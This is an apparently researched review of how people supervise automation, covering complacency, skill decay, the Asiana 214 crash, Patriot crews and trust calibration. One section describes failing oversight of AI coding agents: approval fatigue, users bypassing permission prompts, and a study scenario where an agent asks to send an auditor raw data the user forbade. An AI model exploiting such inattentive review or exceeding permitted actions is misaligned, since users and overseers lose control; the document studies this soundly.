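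The square-root rule assumes that damage grows at a constant rate while a fault lasts. If damage grows with the square of the fault's duration, as it might when a reaction accelerates, the best interval between checks grows only with the cube root of reliability. A hundredfold fall in failures then justifies intervals about 4.6 times as long, rather than ten times. If a fault becomes catastrophic after five minutes, checking less often than every five minutes means that some faults will be found too late, however rare they are. Few supervisors could check that often all night, so the plant would need an automatic alarm or shutdown.

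### The dispute over complacency

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that missing a failure does not prove that a supervisor was complacent, because even an ideal supervisor with limited time will miss some. The operator in the table correctly checks the more reliable sensor every ten hours. If an experimenter counts only faults noticed within half an hour, this operator will score just 5 per cent despite checking as often as they should. To call someone complacent, researchers need to specify how often that person should have checked and then show that they checked less often.

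By this standard, the 1993 experiment is suggestive but incomplete. Participants whose automation varied in reliability had the same three tasks and caught 82 per cent of the failures, so those who caught 33 per cent could probably have done better. But the best division of attention depends on how much a missed malfunction matters compared with poor steering. Without a set penalty for each, we can't tell how many failures the best division would have caught.

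In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey came closer to what Moray and Inagaki asked for. Their participants ran a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed the system's faults. The researchers knew which readings a person needed to open to verify each diagnosis, and they counted how many of these the participant opened. On average, participants opened fewer than they needed to. This method measures checking directly, and it can reveal complacency even when the aid is right. But its standard is stricter than the interval formula, because it requires participants to open every necessary reading, however much time or effort that takes.

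In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel criticize complacency more broadly as a folk model, an everyday label that passes for an explanation. Investigators find that a crew missed a failure, conclude that the crew was complacent, and then cite complacency as the reason for the miss. This account can't be disproved, because the only evidence of complacency is the miss it is supposed to explain. The label is also easily stretched to cover overtrust, boredom and a sensible decision to look elsewhere.

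In reply, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended these concepts in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008). They argued that researchers can measure the concepts separately from the performance they are supposed to explain, and that these measures predict performance. Complacency, for example, can be measured through eye movements. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Metzger and Parasuraman found that when an automated aid failed to flag a conflict, the controllers who missed it had looked at the radar display less than those who detected it.

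That answers the charge of circularity, at least where somebody has recorded where people looked. An accident report that infers complacency from the accident is still circular. Eye-movement records also can't establish whether the controllers looked too little, because that depends on how often they should have checked. "Complacency" is safest as a description of checking that falls below a stated standard. The cause could still be fatigue, workload, a mistaken estimate of reliability or an employer who assigned too many tasks.

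### People who approve the actions of AI agents

AI coding agents have produced much new evidence about how people check automated work. These programs, built on language models, write software and run commands on a user's computer. Many ask for permission before taking certain actions, which is level 5 on Sheridan's scale. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 93 per cent of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97 per cent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The company blames approval fatigue, in which people who must approve many actions stop paying close attention to them.

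An approval rate is poor evidence of inattention. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who makes no mistakes will approve 99.9 per cent, and someone who approves everything without reading will approve 100 per cent. A rise from 93 to 97 per cent could mean that users became careless or that the agent made fewer bad requests. Anthropic points out that users refuse 3 per cent of permission requests, while they reject 39 per cent of the agent's proposed plans. But people can reject a safe plan because they would rather do the work another way, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of scrutiny.

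Researchers can test attention much better with a request they know to be dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

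Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so the formula above would predict less checking than on their own projects. The decline with the number of prompts fits habituation, the weakening of a response with repetition. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

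People who are trying to judge each request also approve many unsafe ones. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send the auditor a file it had earlier filled with raw invoice rows. When an ordinary prompt briefly described the next action, volunteers approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests and took a median of 16.3 seconds per decision. When they saw the original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps, they approved 32.5 per cent and took a median of 38.6 seconds.

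Much of what looks like inattention may therefore be a lack of information. Even a careful reader of the short prompt could not have learned what was in the auditor's file. The volunteers with an ordinary prompt still refused 45 per cent of the unsafe requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers, even though Anthropic's command was meant to be obvious. The volunteers knew their job was to approve or deny requests, and on average half the requests they saw were unsafe. Both facts would encourage them to refuse more readily, although the tasks differ too much to isolate the effect.

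*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who turn off prompts altogether because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session. At a decision time of 16.3 seconds, carefully answering 200 prompts would take 54 minutes, and at 38.6 seconds it would take more than two hours. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports about agents and files that the study examined, and in 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and sometimes went straight to bypassing the prompts.

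Developers report much the same about themselves. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, the figure was 61 per cent, which was not statistically significantly different from the figure for everyone else. A developer can review the code carefully while paying little attention to the commands that produced it, some of which leave no trace in the code.

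Some of this may be a reasonable way to save effort. Respondents were least likely to approve requests to read passwords and other sensitive files without close review, and mistakes there could be serious. But developers of safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action, which is the reverse of what the interval formula implies. Among people who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. These are self-reports, and people who know about such problems may be more aware of their own habits.

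Experience reviewing AI agents' code seems to make people more likely to approve it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers did not become more lenient in general.

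Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as thoroughly as before. Fewer comments don't establish this, since a reviewer who reads every line of better code will also find less to comment on, and the study didn't measure whether the code improved. Review times are also weak evidence. The median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but the code could have spent nearly all of that time waiting for someone to open it.

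Even a reviewer who reads everything may defer to the machine. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with an agent and, 86 per cent of the time, chose the option it had been randomly assigned to favour. The random assignment shows that the agent influenced their choices, but they may still have been paying attention, since an analyst could follow the argument for an option closely and find it convincing. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of such systems also weakens the critical thinking that oversight requires. Counting approvals cannot test that claim, because the count does not show what the reviewer could have noticed.

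Experienced users also change how they supervise. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, which found that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, they have given up prompts that they might approve without reading, and now have to notice problems unprompted. The interruptions show that they catch some problems, but not how many they miss.

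## What hands-on experience of the task gives a supervisor

A supervisor has to know how the process should behave to notice a problem without being prompted. Much of this comes from task familiarity, the knowledge and skill people gain by doing the task by hand. An operator who has run a reactor manually has at some point opened the cooling valve too far, seen the temperature fall below target ten minutes later, and learned to ease off sooner. Somebody who has only watched the computer run the reactor has seen the valve and the temperature change, but has never had to predict how moving the valve would affect the temperature.

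### What people learn by controlling a process

Bainbridge describes studies of operators moving a plant from one steady level to another. Experienced operators made as few adjustments as possible, and the output moved smoothly to the new level. With inexperienced operators, the output swung back and forth around the target. The experienced operators had learned how far to turn a control and how long to wait before judging the result. Both depend on the load, the product and the state of the equipment, so an instructor can't simply give trainees the numbers.

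Controlling a process also lets people test it. If a temperature reading has not moved for an hour, an operator used to manual work can check for a frozen sensor by opening the steam valve slightly and seeing whether the reading changes after the usual delay. Someone who only monitors has to wait for the computer to move the valve, and may not know how large a change to expect.

Practical knowledge should also be easier to recall when a failure leaves little time. Bainbridge argues that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they develop knowledge of a process only by applying what they know and seeing whether it works. She expects operators who learn theory in a classroom without practical exercises to understand little of it and remember even less. She reasons from how memory works and doesn't compare operators trained with and without these exercises.

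### Kessel and Wickens's experiment

Kessel and Wickens, in *The Internal Model*, tested whether controlling a system makes people better at monitoring it later. Students at the University of Illinois used a stick to keep a cursor on a moving target. Now and then the cursor's response to the stick changed, and they had to pull a trigger as soon as they noticed. If someone held the stick at an angle *u* for *t* seconds, the stick moved the cursor by (in suitable units):

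distance = (1 − *a*)*ut* + ½*aut*²

The first term is movement at a steady speed, and the second is movement that keeps getting faster. The value of *a* was 0.3 normally and 0.9 after a failure. After two seconds, the cursor has gone equally far in both cases, but when the person centres the stick, it drifts on at a speed of *aut*, which is three times as fast after the failure. People at the controls know when they centred the stick, and soon find that they have to correct earlier than usual. People watching an autopilot see only the cursor, which random disturbances were also moving.

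The experiment lasted six consecutive days. One group controlled the cursor for three days and then monitored an autopilot for three. A second group did the same in reverse order, and a third monitored throughout. Each three-day block began with a day of training, so everyone had seen the failures before the researchers started scoring.

In the first block, the controllers detected failures faster and more accurately than the monitors. When the controllers became monitors, they did better than people monitoring for the first time. The group that had already monitored for three days showed no such gain, so the former controllers' advantage probably did not come from getting used to the laboratory. Monitoring first gave new controllers a small advantage on their first day of testing, but it had disappeared by the second.

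But in an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people who alternated between controlling and monitoring were no better as monitors than the students in the new experiment who had never controlled the cursor. Perhaps manual experience helps only if it comes first and without interruption. Kessel and Wickens suggest that alternating taught people to rely on what they saw and neglect what they felt through the stick. That would explain why the earlier participants were worse controllers, but not why controlling the cursor failed to make them better monitors.

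The sample was also small and narrow, with 18 right-handed male students, six in each group. The abstract gives the number as 16, but the statistical tests fit 18. The task was far simpler than running a plant. Failures came about every 30 seconds, so the experiment provides little evidence about watching for rare ones. It is good evidence that people can learn something from controlling a system that they later use when monitoring it, but it only weakly indicates how much an experienced operator would gain.

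### How skills fade without practice

Skill decay is the loss of a skill through lack of use. Bainbridge warns that a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. On taking over, this operator may set the process swinging and then struggle to tell whether a fault or their own clumsy corrections are the cause. Correcting the swings also adds work when the operator is least able to handle it.

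Bainbridge's longer-term warning concerns the next generation of operators. Former manual operators supervised the automated plants of the early 1980s, and there was concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. If careers last 30 years and staff turn over steadily, then ten years after a plant automates, a third of its operators will never have run it by hand. The plant's record may not show this change, since the experienced operators may still be handling the difficult shifts. Bainbridge knew of one plant where the operators switched the process to manual on night shifts unless managers were present. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, including to their status, but running the process by hand would also have kept the operators in practice.

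Some skills last much longer than others. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and then stopped them flying for four months. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but were significantly worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the flight. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues asked whether the same happens to pilots who fly constantly but leave much of the work to automation. They tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. A copilot working with the researchers carried out routine tasks but did not point out mistakes.

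The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound, although only two ever practised with the autopilot and the flight director (which shows pilots how to steer) both switched off. On arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 10 per cent of cases when flying by hand and 2 per cent on autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant. They did worse during an abandoned landing, the busiest phase, missing the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases in one of the hand-flown conditions.

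Navigating without the flight computer caused more trouble. Seven of the 16 pilots misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and only one completed the exercise without a navigation error. Nearly all could still tune the radio beacons and fly to them. They had more difficulty working out where they were, checking the chart and preparing for the next step, all of which the computer normally does.

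The researchers also made instruments fail, having secretly disabled the system that would normally warn the crew.

| Faulty instrument | Pilots who remarked on a problem | Checked other instruments | What happened | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 | 11 | 12 left their assigned altitude | 13 |
| Heading indicator | 15 | 10 | 6 left their assigned heading | 9 |
| All airspeed indicators | 16 | 15 | 15 slowed until the stall warning went off | 15 |

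Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, so inattention explains little of this. The five pilots who did not check the other altimeters all left their altitude. Pilots who said their airline's training included practice with puzzling instrument readings did no better, possibly because it covered only a few familiar faults.

Roughly every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. The researchers suggest that these pilots habitually stop following the flight when the computer navigates, and so lose the practice that monitoring could have given them. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Some pilots may also be less attentive in general, which would produce both the wandering and the errors without any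 loss of skill. The researchers tested each pilot once and had no earlier scores, so they could not measure a decline in skill directly.

### Doctors after routine use of AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and after the AI arrived they worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared the doctors' performance without AI in 795 examinations from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after.

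Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI. The centres also became much busier after Poland suspended its screening programme at the start of 2022, which freed them to take more patients from the waiting list. They performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without AI. Hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took.

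Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. They had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time to lose that skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused when working without the AI. Such a change of habit might reverse more easily than a loss of skill.

A Norwegian trial found no clear decline in doctors' detection of polyps after they stopped using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after its use. It measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 per cent before, 26.7 per cent during and 27.2 per cent after. For inexperienced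 doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, no significant gain remained once the AI was removed, so the AI helped inexperienced doctors while they used it, but there was no clear evidence that they learned from it.

The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is imprecise enough to be consistent with a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The working arrangements also differed, since the Polish doctors kept switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians lost it altogether and had to readjust. If the problem is a habit of relying on AI, alternating days might sustain that habit.

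### Programmers who learn with AI help

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin studied people acquiring a skill, rather than experienced doctors who already had one to lose. They randomly assigned 52 programmers, most of them junior, to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant, then gave everyone a quiz without AI. The assisted group averaged 50 per cent and the unassisted group 67 per cent. The assisted group finished slightly faster, but the difference was not statistically significant.

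The largest gap was on questions about debugging, the skill a supervisor of AI-written code most needs. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them what errors in this library look like. How people used the assistant also seems to have mattered. Those who asked it to explain concepts scored much better than those who had it write the code. But participants chose their own approach, so the better learners may have been the ones who asked better questions. The quiz came straight after the task, so it doesn't measure what anyone remembered months later.

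Other results are less discouraging. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who trained with a code generator did slightly but not significantly better a week later than those who trained without one. But they also modified code by hand in exercises during the training, which may have given them the practice that the generator took away. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Users who showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except among those on the rosters of two elite competitions that ban AI. Strong programmers may use AI to practise more, or the competitions may admit only those who do.

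Employers cannot easily tell which of these is happening to their own staff. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the data companies collect on AI use show what people produce with it far more readily than what they are learning. For example, two junior programmers can submit equally good code when only one could repair it without help.

### The Patriot crews

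Operators of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system became supervisors with too little training. Patriot's computer tracks objects in the sky and classifies them as aircraft or missiles. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the Army came to trust this mode after using it against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and then reduced its crews' experience and training. Hawley is a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, and the views are his own.

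During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. In the F-18 case, interference created a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready without intending to fire. The officer did not know, or did not remember, that in automatic mode a ready launcher would fire by itself. The officer lacked knowledge of the machine's modes, which is separate from knowing how to identify aircraft and missiles.

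The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training, according to Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*. The board criticised the training's emphasis on rote drills over judgement. Drills suit a job with a fixed sequence, such as setting up the equipment, but in an air battle the right next step depends on what the tracks mean, and a trainee could pass every drill without understanding the battle as a whole. Hawley and colleagues cite general estimates, not derived from Patriot crews, that a complex skill takes 5,000 to 10,000 hours of practice. The lower figure is about two years of full-time work. The practice also has to include coaching and feedback, but much of the unit training Hawley and colleagues observed let crews play through scenarios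 with little of either.

Two accidents cannot show that better-trained crews would have held their fire. Hawley also blames the design, because automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence the system's decisions. In 1992, 11 years before the accidents, he wrote a paper warning the Army about relying on that mode. He therefore has a stake in this explanation, but his early warning also supports it. Since the accidents, the Army has added similar incidents to its training. Crews still make the same kinds of mistakes in tests that depart from the script, and Hawley is no longer sure what adequate training for this job would be.

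### Which skills a supervisor still needs

Patriot operators do not need to practise guiding interceptors by hand, because the calculations are too complex and the time too short for a person. Other manual skills may be just as unnecessary. Maintaining them takes time that people could spend learning something more useful, and letting them decline may not matter if the machine does the task better.

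In a comment for journalists published by the Science Media Centre, an expert made this argument about the Polish colonoscopy study, saying "who cares if more cancer is identified", and said the study indicated that AI still found more cancers overall. The study's figures don't show that. Examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, compared with 22.4 per cent when the same doctors worked without AI in those months and 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced. The difference between the rate with AI and the earlier rate was not statistically significant after adjustment, so the centres may have gained nothing. The argument would be sound if AI found more than the doctors ever had without it and was always available.

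A supervisor should keep a manual skill if the answer to either of these questions is yes:

1. **Taking over.** Could the automation fail in a way that leaves the supervisor to do this task, with no safe way to stop and nobody else able to do it in time?
2. **Judging the machine.** Does the supervisor have to decide whether the machine is right, and does that decision depend on knowledge that comes from doing the task?

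| Skill | Needed to take over? | Needed to judge the machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a reactor steady by hand | Yes, unless the plant can shut down safely | Yes, to know what a normal response looks like |
| Tuning a radio beacon | Only while beacons are the backup | No |
| Keeping track of an aircraft's position | Yes | Yes |
| Guiding an interceptor missile | No, a person is too slow | No |
| Telling an aircraft from a missile | Yes, if the system cannot classify the track | Yes |
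| Finding adenomas unaided | Yes, whenever the AI is unavailable | Yes, to catch what it misses |

The second question is easier to overlook. A company might install a perfect backup and conclude that its operators no longer need to understand the process, while still expecting them to decide when to use the backup. "Manual flying" is also too broad a category, as the two navigation skills in the table show. An airline could stop teaching pilots to use radio beacons once its aircraft no longer depend on them, but the pilots would still need to know their position.

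A skill that passes the test may still cost more to maintain than it saves. If failures that require the skill happen *f* times a year, practice lowers the chance of mishandling one by *p*, and mishandling one costs *L*, then practice saves *fpL* a year on average. Suppose an operator has to stabilise the reactor by hand once every five years, and practice cuts the chance of losing a $200,000 batch from 50 to 10 per cent. Practice then saves 0.2 × 0.4 × $200,000, or $16,000 a year. If any of the plant's ten operators might be on duty, they all need the practice, so the plant can spend up to $1,600 a year on each before practice costs more than it saves.

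If the same failure happened once in 50 years, the plant could justify only $160 of practice per operator, and an automatic shutdown would probably be a better investment. An airline can't use a shutdown in place of training for failures in flight, and *L* includes the lives of everyone on board, so even a very rare failure can justify a lot of training.

New supervisors first have to acquire these skills. In *The Human Side of Automation*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) draw on earlier work by Wiener and Curry to advise that training will often have to start with manual operation and then move to automated operation. Operators who have done both have some basis for judging whether the automation is performing well. The same order helped the students in Kessel and Wickens's experiment, but they spent only three days controlling a cursor, so the result doesn't show how long the manual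 stage should last in airline or army training.

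## Learning how the automation behaves and where it fails

A supervisor who knows the task well can still misread the machine that does it. Automation familiarity is knowledge of how the machine works, what modes it has and how it fails. A mode is a setting that determines what the machine controls and its target. Suppose the reactor's controller has one mode that holds the temperature steady and another that leaves the cooling valve wherever the operator last put it. An operator with 20 years of manual experience will recognise a rising temperature at once, but may wait for the controller to correct it if he or she thinks the controller is in the first mode when it is in the second.

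### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 from Seoul approached San Francisco too low and too slowly, and hit a seawall short of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) describes the flight, drawing on the investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The captain at the controls was still training on the 777 and had flown it for only 33.5 of his 9,684 flying hours. The instructor beside him had 3,208 hours in 777s but was instructing for the first time. A third pilot observed from the seat behind.

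Asiana Airlines Flight 214 was approaching in clear weather, but the radio signal that normally guides aircraft down the correct slope was out of service. The pilots had to manage the descent without it, and about five nautical miles from the runway they were 450 feet too high. Until then, the autothrottle, which moves the engines' thrust levers, had been holding the speed they selected. NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* and the slides in NTSB's *Operational Factors* explain how it stopped doing so.

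| What the pilots did | What the autothrottle did | What the crew missed |
|---|---|---|
| The captain set 3,000 feet, the altitude to climb to if they abandoned the landing | Kept holding the selected speed | The captain apparently forgot this setting within a minute |
| He selected "flight level change" mode, expecting a faster descent | Added thrust for a climb, because 3,000 feet was above the aircraft | He did not announce the mode, and the instructor was busy with the flaps |
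| He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle | Changed to "hold" mode and stopped controlling speed | None of the three pilots noticed the change |
| The pilots switched off the flight directors, but never both at once | Stayed in hold | Having both off together would have restored speed control |
| They continued the landing at 500 feet | Stayed in hold, with the engines at idle | The speed was correct, at 137 knots, but falling rapidly |

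The correct speed at 500 feet was misleading because the aircraft was slowing through 137 knots, from too fast to too slow. According to *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015), the instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low speed and the captain took at least 24. The instructor pushed the thrust levers forward when the aircraft was below 100 feet, too late to climb away.

### Mode awareness

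Mode awareness means knowing which mode the machine is in and what it will do in that mode. The captain knew neither. He missed the change to hold, and he told investigators that he thought the autothrottle was "always working" and would maintain the selected speed even after he had moved the levers by hand. Even if he had read "hold" on the display, he might have expected the autothrottle to maintain the speed.

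He was also counting on a "wake-up" function that adds thrust when an aircraft flies too slowly, but it does not work in hold mode. According to Informa Markets, the function would have worked if the autothrottle had been completely disconnected, which few people would guess.

Much more experienced people had also failed to understand this feature. FlightGlobal reports that one was a government test pilot flying the Boeing 787, which has a similar autothrottle. The head of training at a large 777 operator did not think the feature was widely known. According to AOPA, board member Robert Sumwalt said at the NTSB's hearing that a pilot could work it out by piecing the documentation together, but that it was not clear anywhere.

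A ground instructor at Asiana may nevertheless have told the captain about the exception. Rosenkrans reports that the instructor remembered warning a group of students that included the captain. The instructor called it an "anomaly", although Boeing had designed the system to work this way. Rosenkrans also cites a 2012 study in which 60 per cent of pilots said they did not feel fully comfortable with their aircraft's automation until they had used it on regular flights for about three months. The pilots estimated that 42 per cent of what they learned about the automation came from those flights.

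The captain's mistaken mental model only partly explains the accident. The NTSB also blamed fatigue, weak training in visual approaches and poor supervision by the instructor, and the speed was visible on the instruments. But because the pilots believed the autothrottle was controlling the speed, they had a reason to look elsewhere during a busy approach.

The NTSB recommended that Asiana reinforce its procedures for changing modes and announcing the changes, which give the other pilot a chance to catch a mistake. Sheridan, who discusses the crash in *Automation as alien*, agrees that more training is one answer but asks whether some systems have too many modes for a busy operator to follow. On flight 214, whether the aircraft would hold its speed depended on the selected mode, on whether someone had moved the levers, and on both flight directors. A pilot who knew what each of these did could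 still fail to predict their combined effect.

### Trust that fits the situation

In *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, Sheridan (2019) defines seven conditions for trust in a machine, one of which is familiarity. The paper separates the conditions that describe the machine from those that describe its user.

| Condition | Meaning | Describes |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The machine makes few errors | Machine |
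| Usefulness | It does what matters most | Machine |
| Robustness | It copes with variations of the task | Machine |
| Understandability | It reveals how and why it acts | Machine |
| Explication of intent | It communicates what it will do next | Machine |
| Familiarity | The user has past experience of it | User |
| Dependence | The user relies on it rather than on other ways of doing the task | User |

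Familiarity can therefore grow without the machine becoming any more trustworthy. A pilot might become comfortable with an autothrottle over hundreds of flights without ever flying slowly in hold mode. The importance of each condition also varies by system. For the automatic shutdown of a nuclear reactor, Sheridan thinks reliability is critical and the other conditions are essentially irrelevant, because the system has to act instantly and without an operator.

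Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See describe two ways trust can fail to match. Overtrust leads people to rely on a machine beyond its abilities, and distrust leads them to reject help they could use. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. The two can differ, for instance when an operator trusts a machine but has no time to switch it on.

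An operator's trust can also match the automation's average reliability and still be wrong in each situation. Lee and See therefore ask how specific trust is, meaning whether it distinguishes between the machine's functions and modes, and whether it changes as conditions change. Suppose the reactor's controller makes 1,000 decisions a week. It gets wrong 1 per cent of the 900 it makes during steady running and 30 per cent of the 100 it makes during product changeovers. Overall it is right 96.1 per cent of the time, so an operator who always trusts it to that degree trusts it slightly too little during steady running and far too much during changeovers.

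An operator who has time to check 100 of the week's decisions, and picks them at random, will find about 4 of the 39 errors. If the operator knows that the controller makes most of its errors on changeovers, they can spend the same time checking every changeover decision and find 30.

### Warnings and staged failures

A trainer can tell supervisors that the machine sometimes fails or let them experience a failure. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology compared the two methods using the simulated life-support system that Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used to measure checking. An automated aid sounds an alarm when something breaks and then diagnoses the fault. A person makes an omission error by missing a fault because the aid gave no alarm, and a commission error by acting on a wrong diagnosis.

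Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 participants to use a diagnostic aid. During training, they exposed some participants to wrong diagnoses and only warned the others that the aid could fail. Participants who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis in the test, about 21 per cent of participants accepted it.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested missed alarms instead. They recruited 24 engineering students and analysed the results of 23. All learned to find faults by hand and received an explicit warning to cross-check the aid. For half of them, the aid then failed to report two of the ten training faults. In the 100-minute test, the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

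| | Warning only | Warning and two missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| People who missed the first silent fault | 80% | 18% |
| People who missed the second silent fault | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings opened to verify a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| People who accepted the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Experiencing missed alarms made people watch the system more closely while the aid was silent, and far fewer of them missed the first fault it failed to report. By the second such fault, people without that experience did nearly as well, apparently because they had learned from the first that the aid could miss faults. In a plant, learning this way would mean missing a real fault.

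The groups were small, so 80 and 18 per cent represent about eight people in ten and two in eleven. The experimenter also told the students who experienced missed alarms how well they had detected faults, which may account for some of their improvement. Because everyone received the warning, the experiment shows that a warning was not enough for most people, but not whether it helps compared with saying nothing.

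The students' learning was also narrow. Missed alarms did not make them more likely to check diagnoses or reject the wrong one. In an earlier experiment reported by Bahner and colleagues, wrong diagnoses during training led people to check diagnoses but not to watch more closely when the aid gave no alarm. Participants apparently trusted or distrusted the alarms and the diagnoses separately.

Such specific trust is accurate if only one function is faulty. But a trainer then has to stage each important kind of failure, since supervisors may not generalise from one to another. Bahner and colleagues note that Muir and Moray (1996) found instead that distrust spread between functions, so whether it spreads may depend on how separate the functions seem to the user.

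### First and second failures

Even people who check a machine's advice may fail to take in what they see. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, gave 42 students one of three versions of the life-support aid and warned them to verify its diagnoses. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Eighteen students accepted it, between 36 and 50 per cent of each group. Of 14 people working without an aid, 13 identified the fault correctly, so it was not especially hard to diagnose.

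Eleven of the 18 people who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. People who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Supervisors who are taught only to open the right screens may therefore check them and still miss mistakes.

In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues tested whether experiencing one failure makes people less likely to accept the next wrong diagnosis. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) had already reported the same results. Half of the 88 students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. All of the students then received 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many accepted that final diagnosis.

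| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

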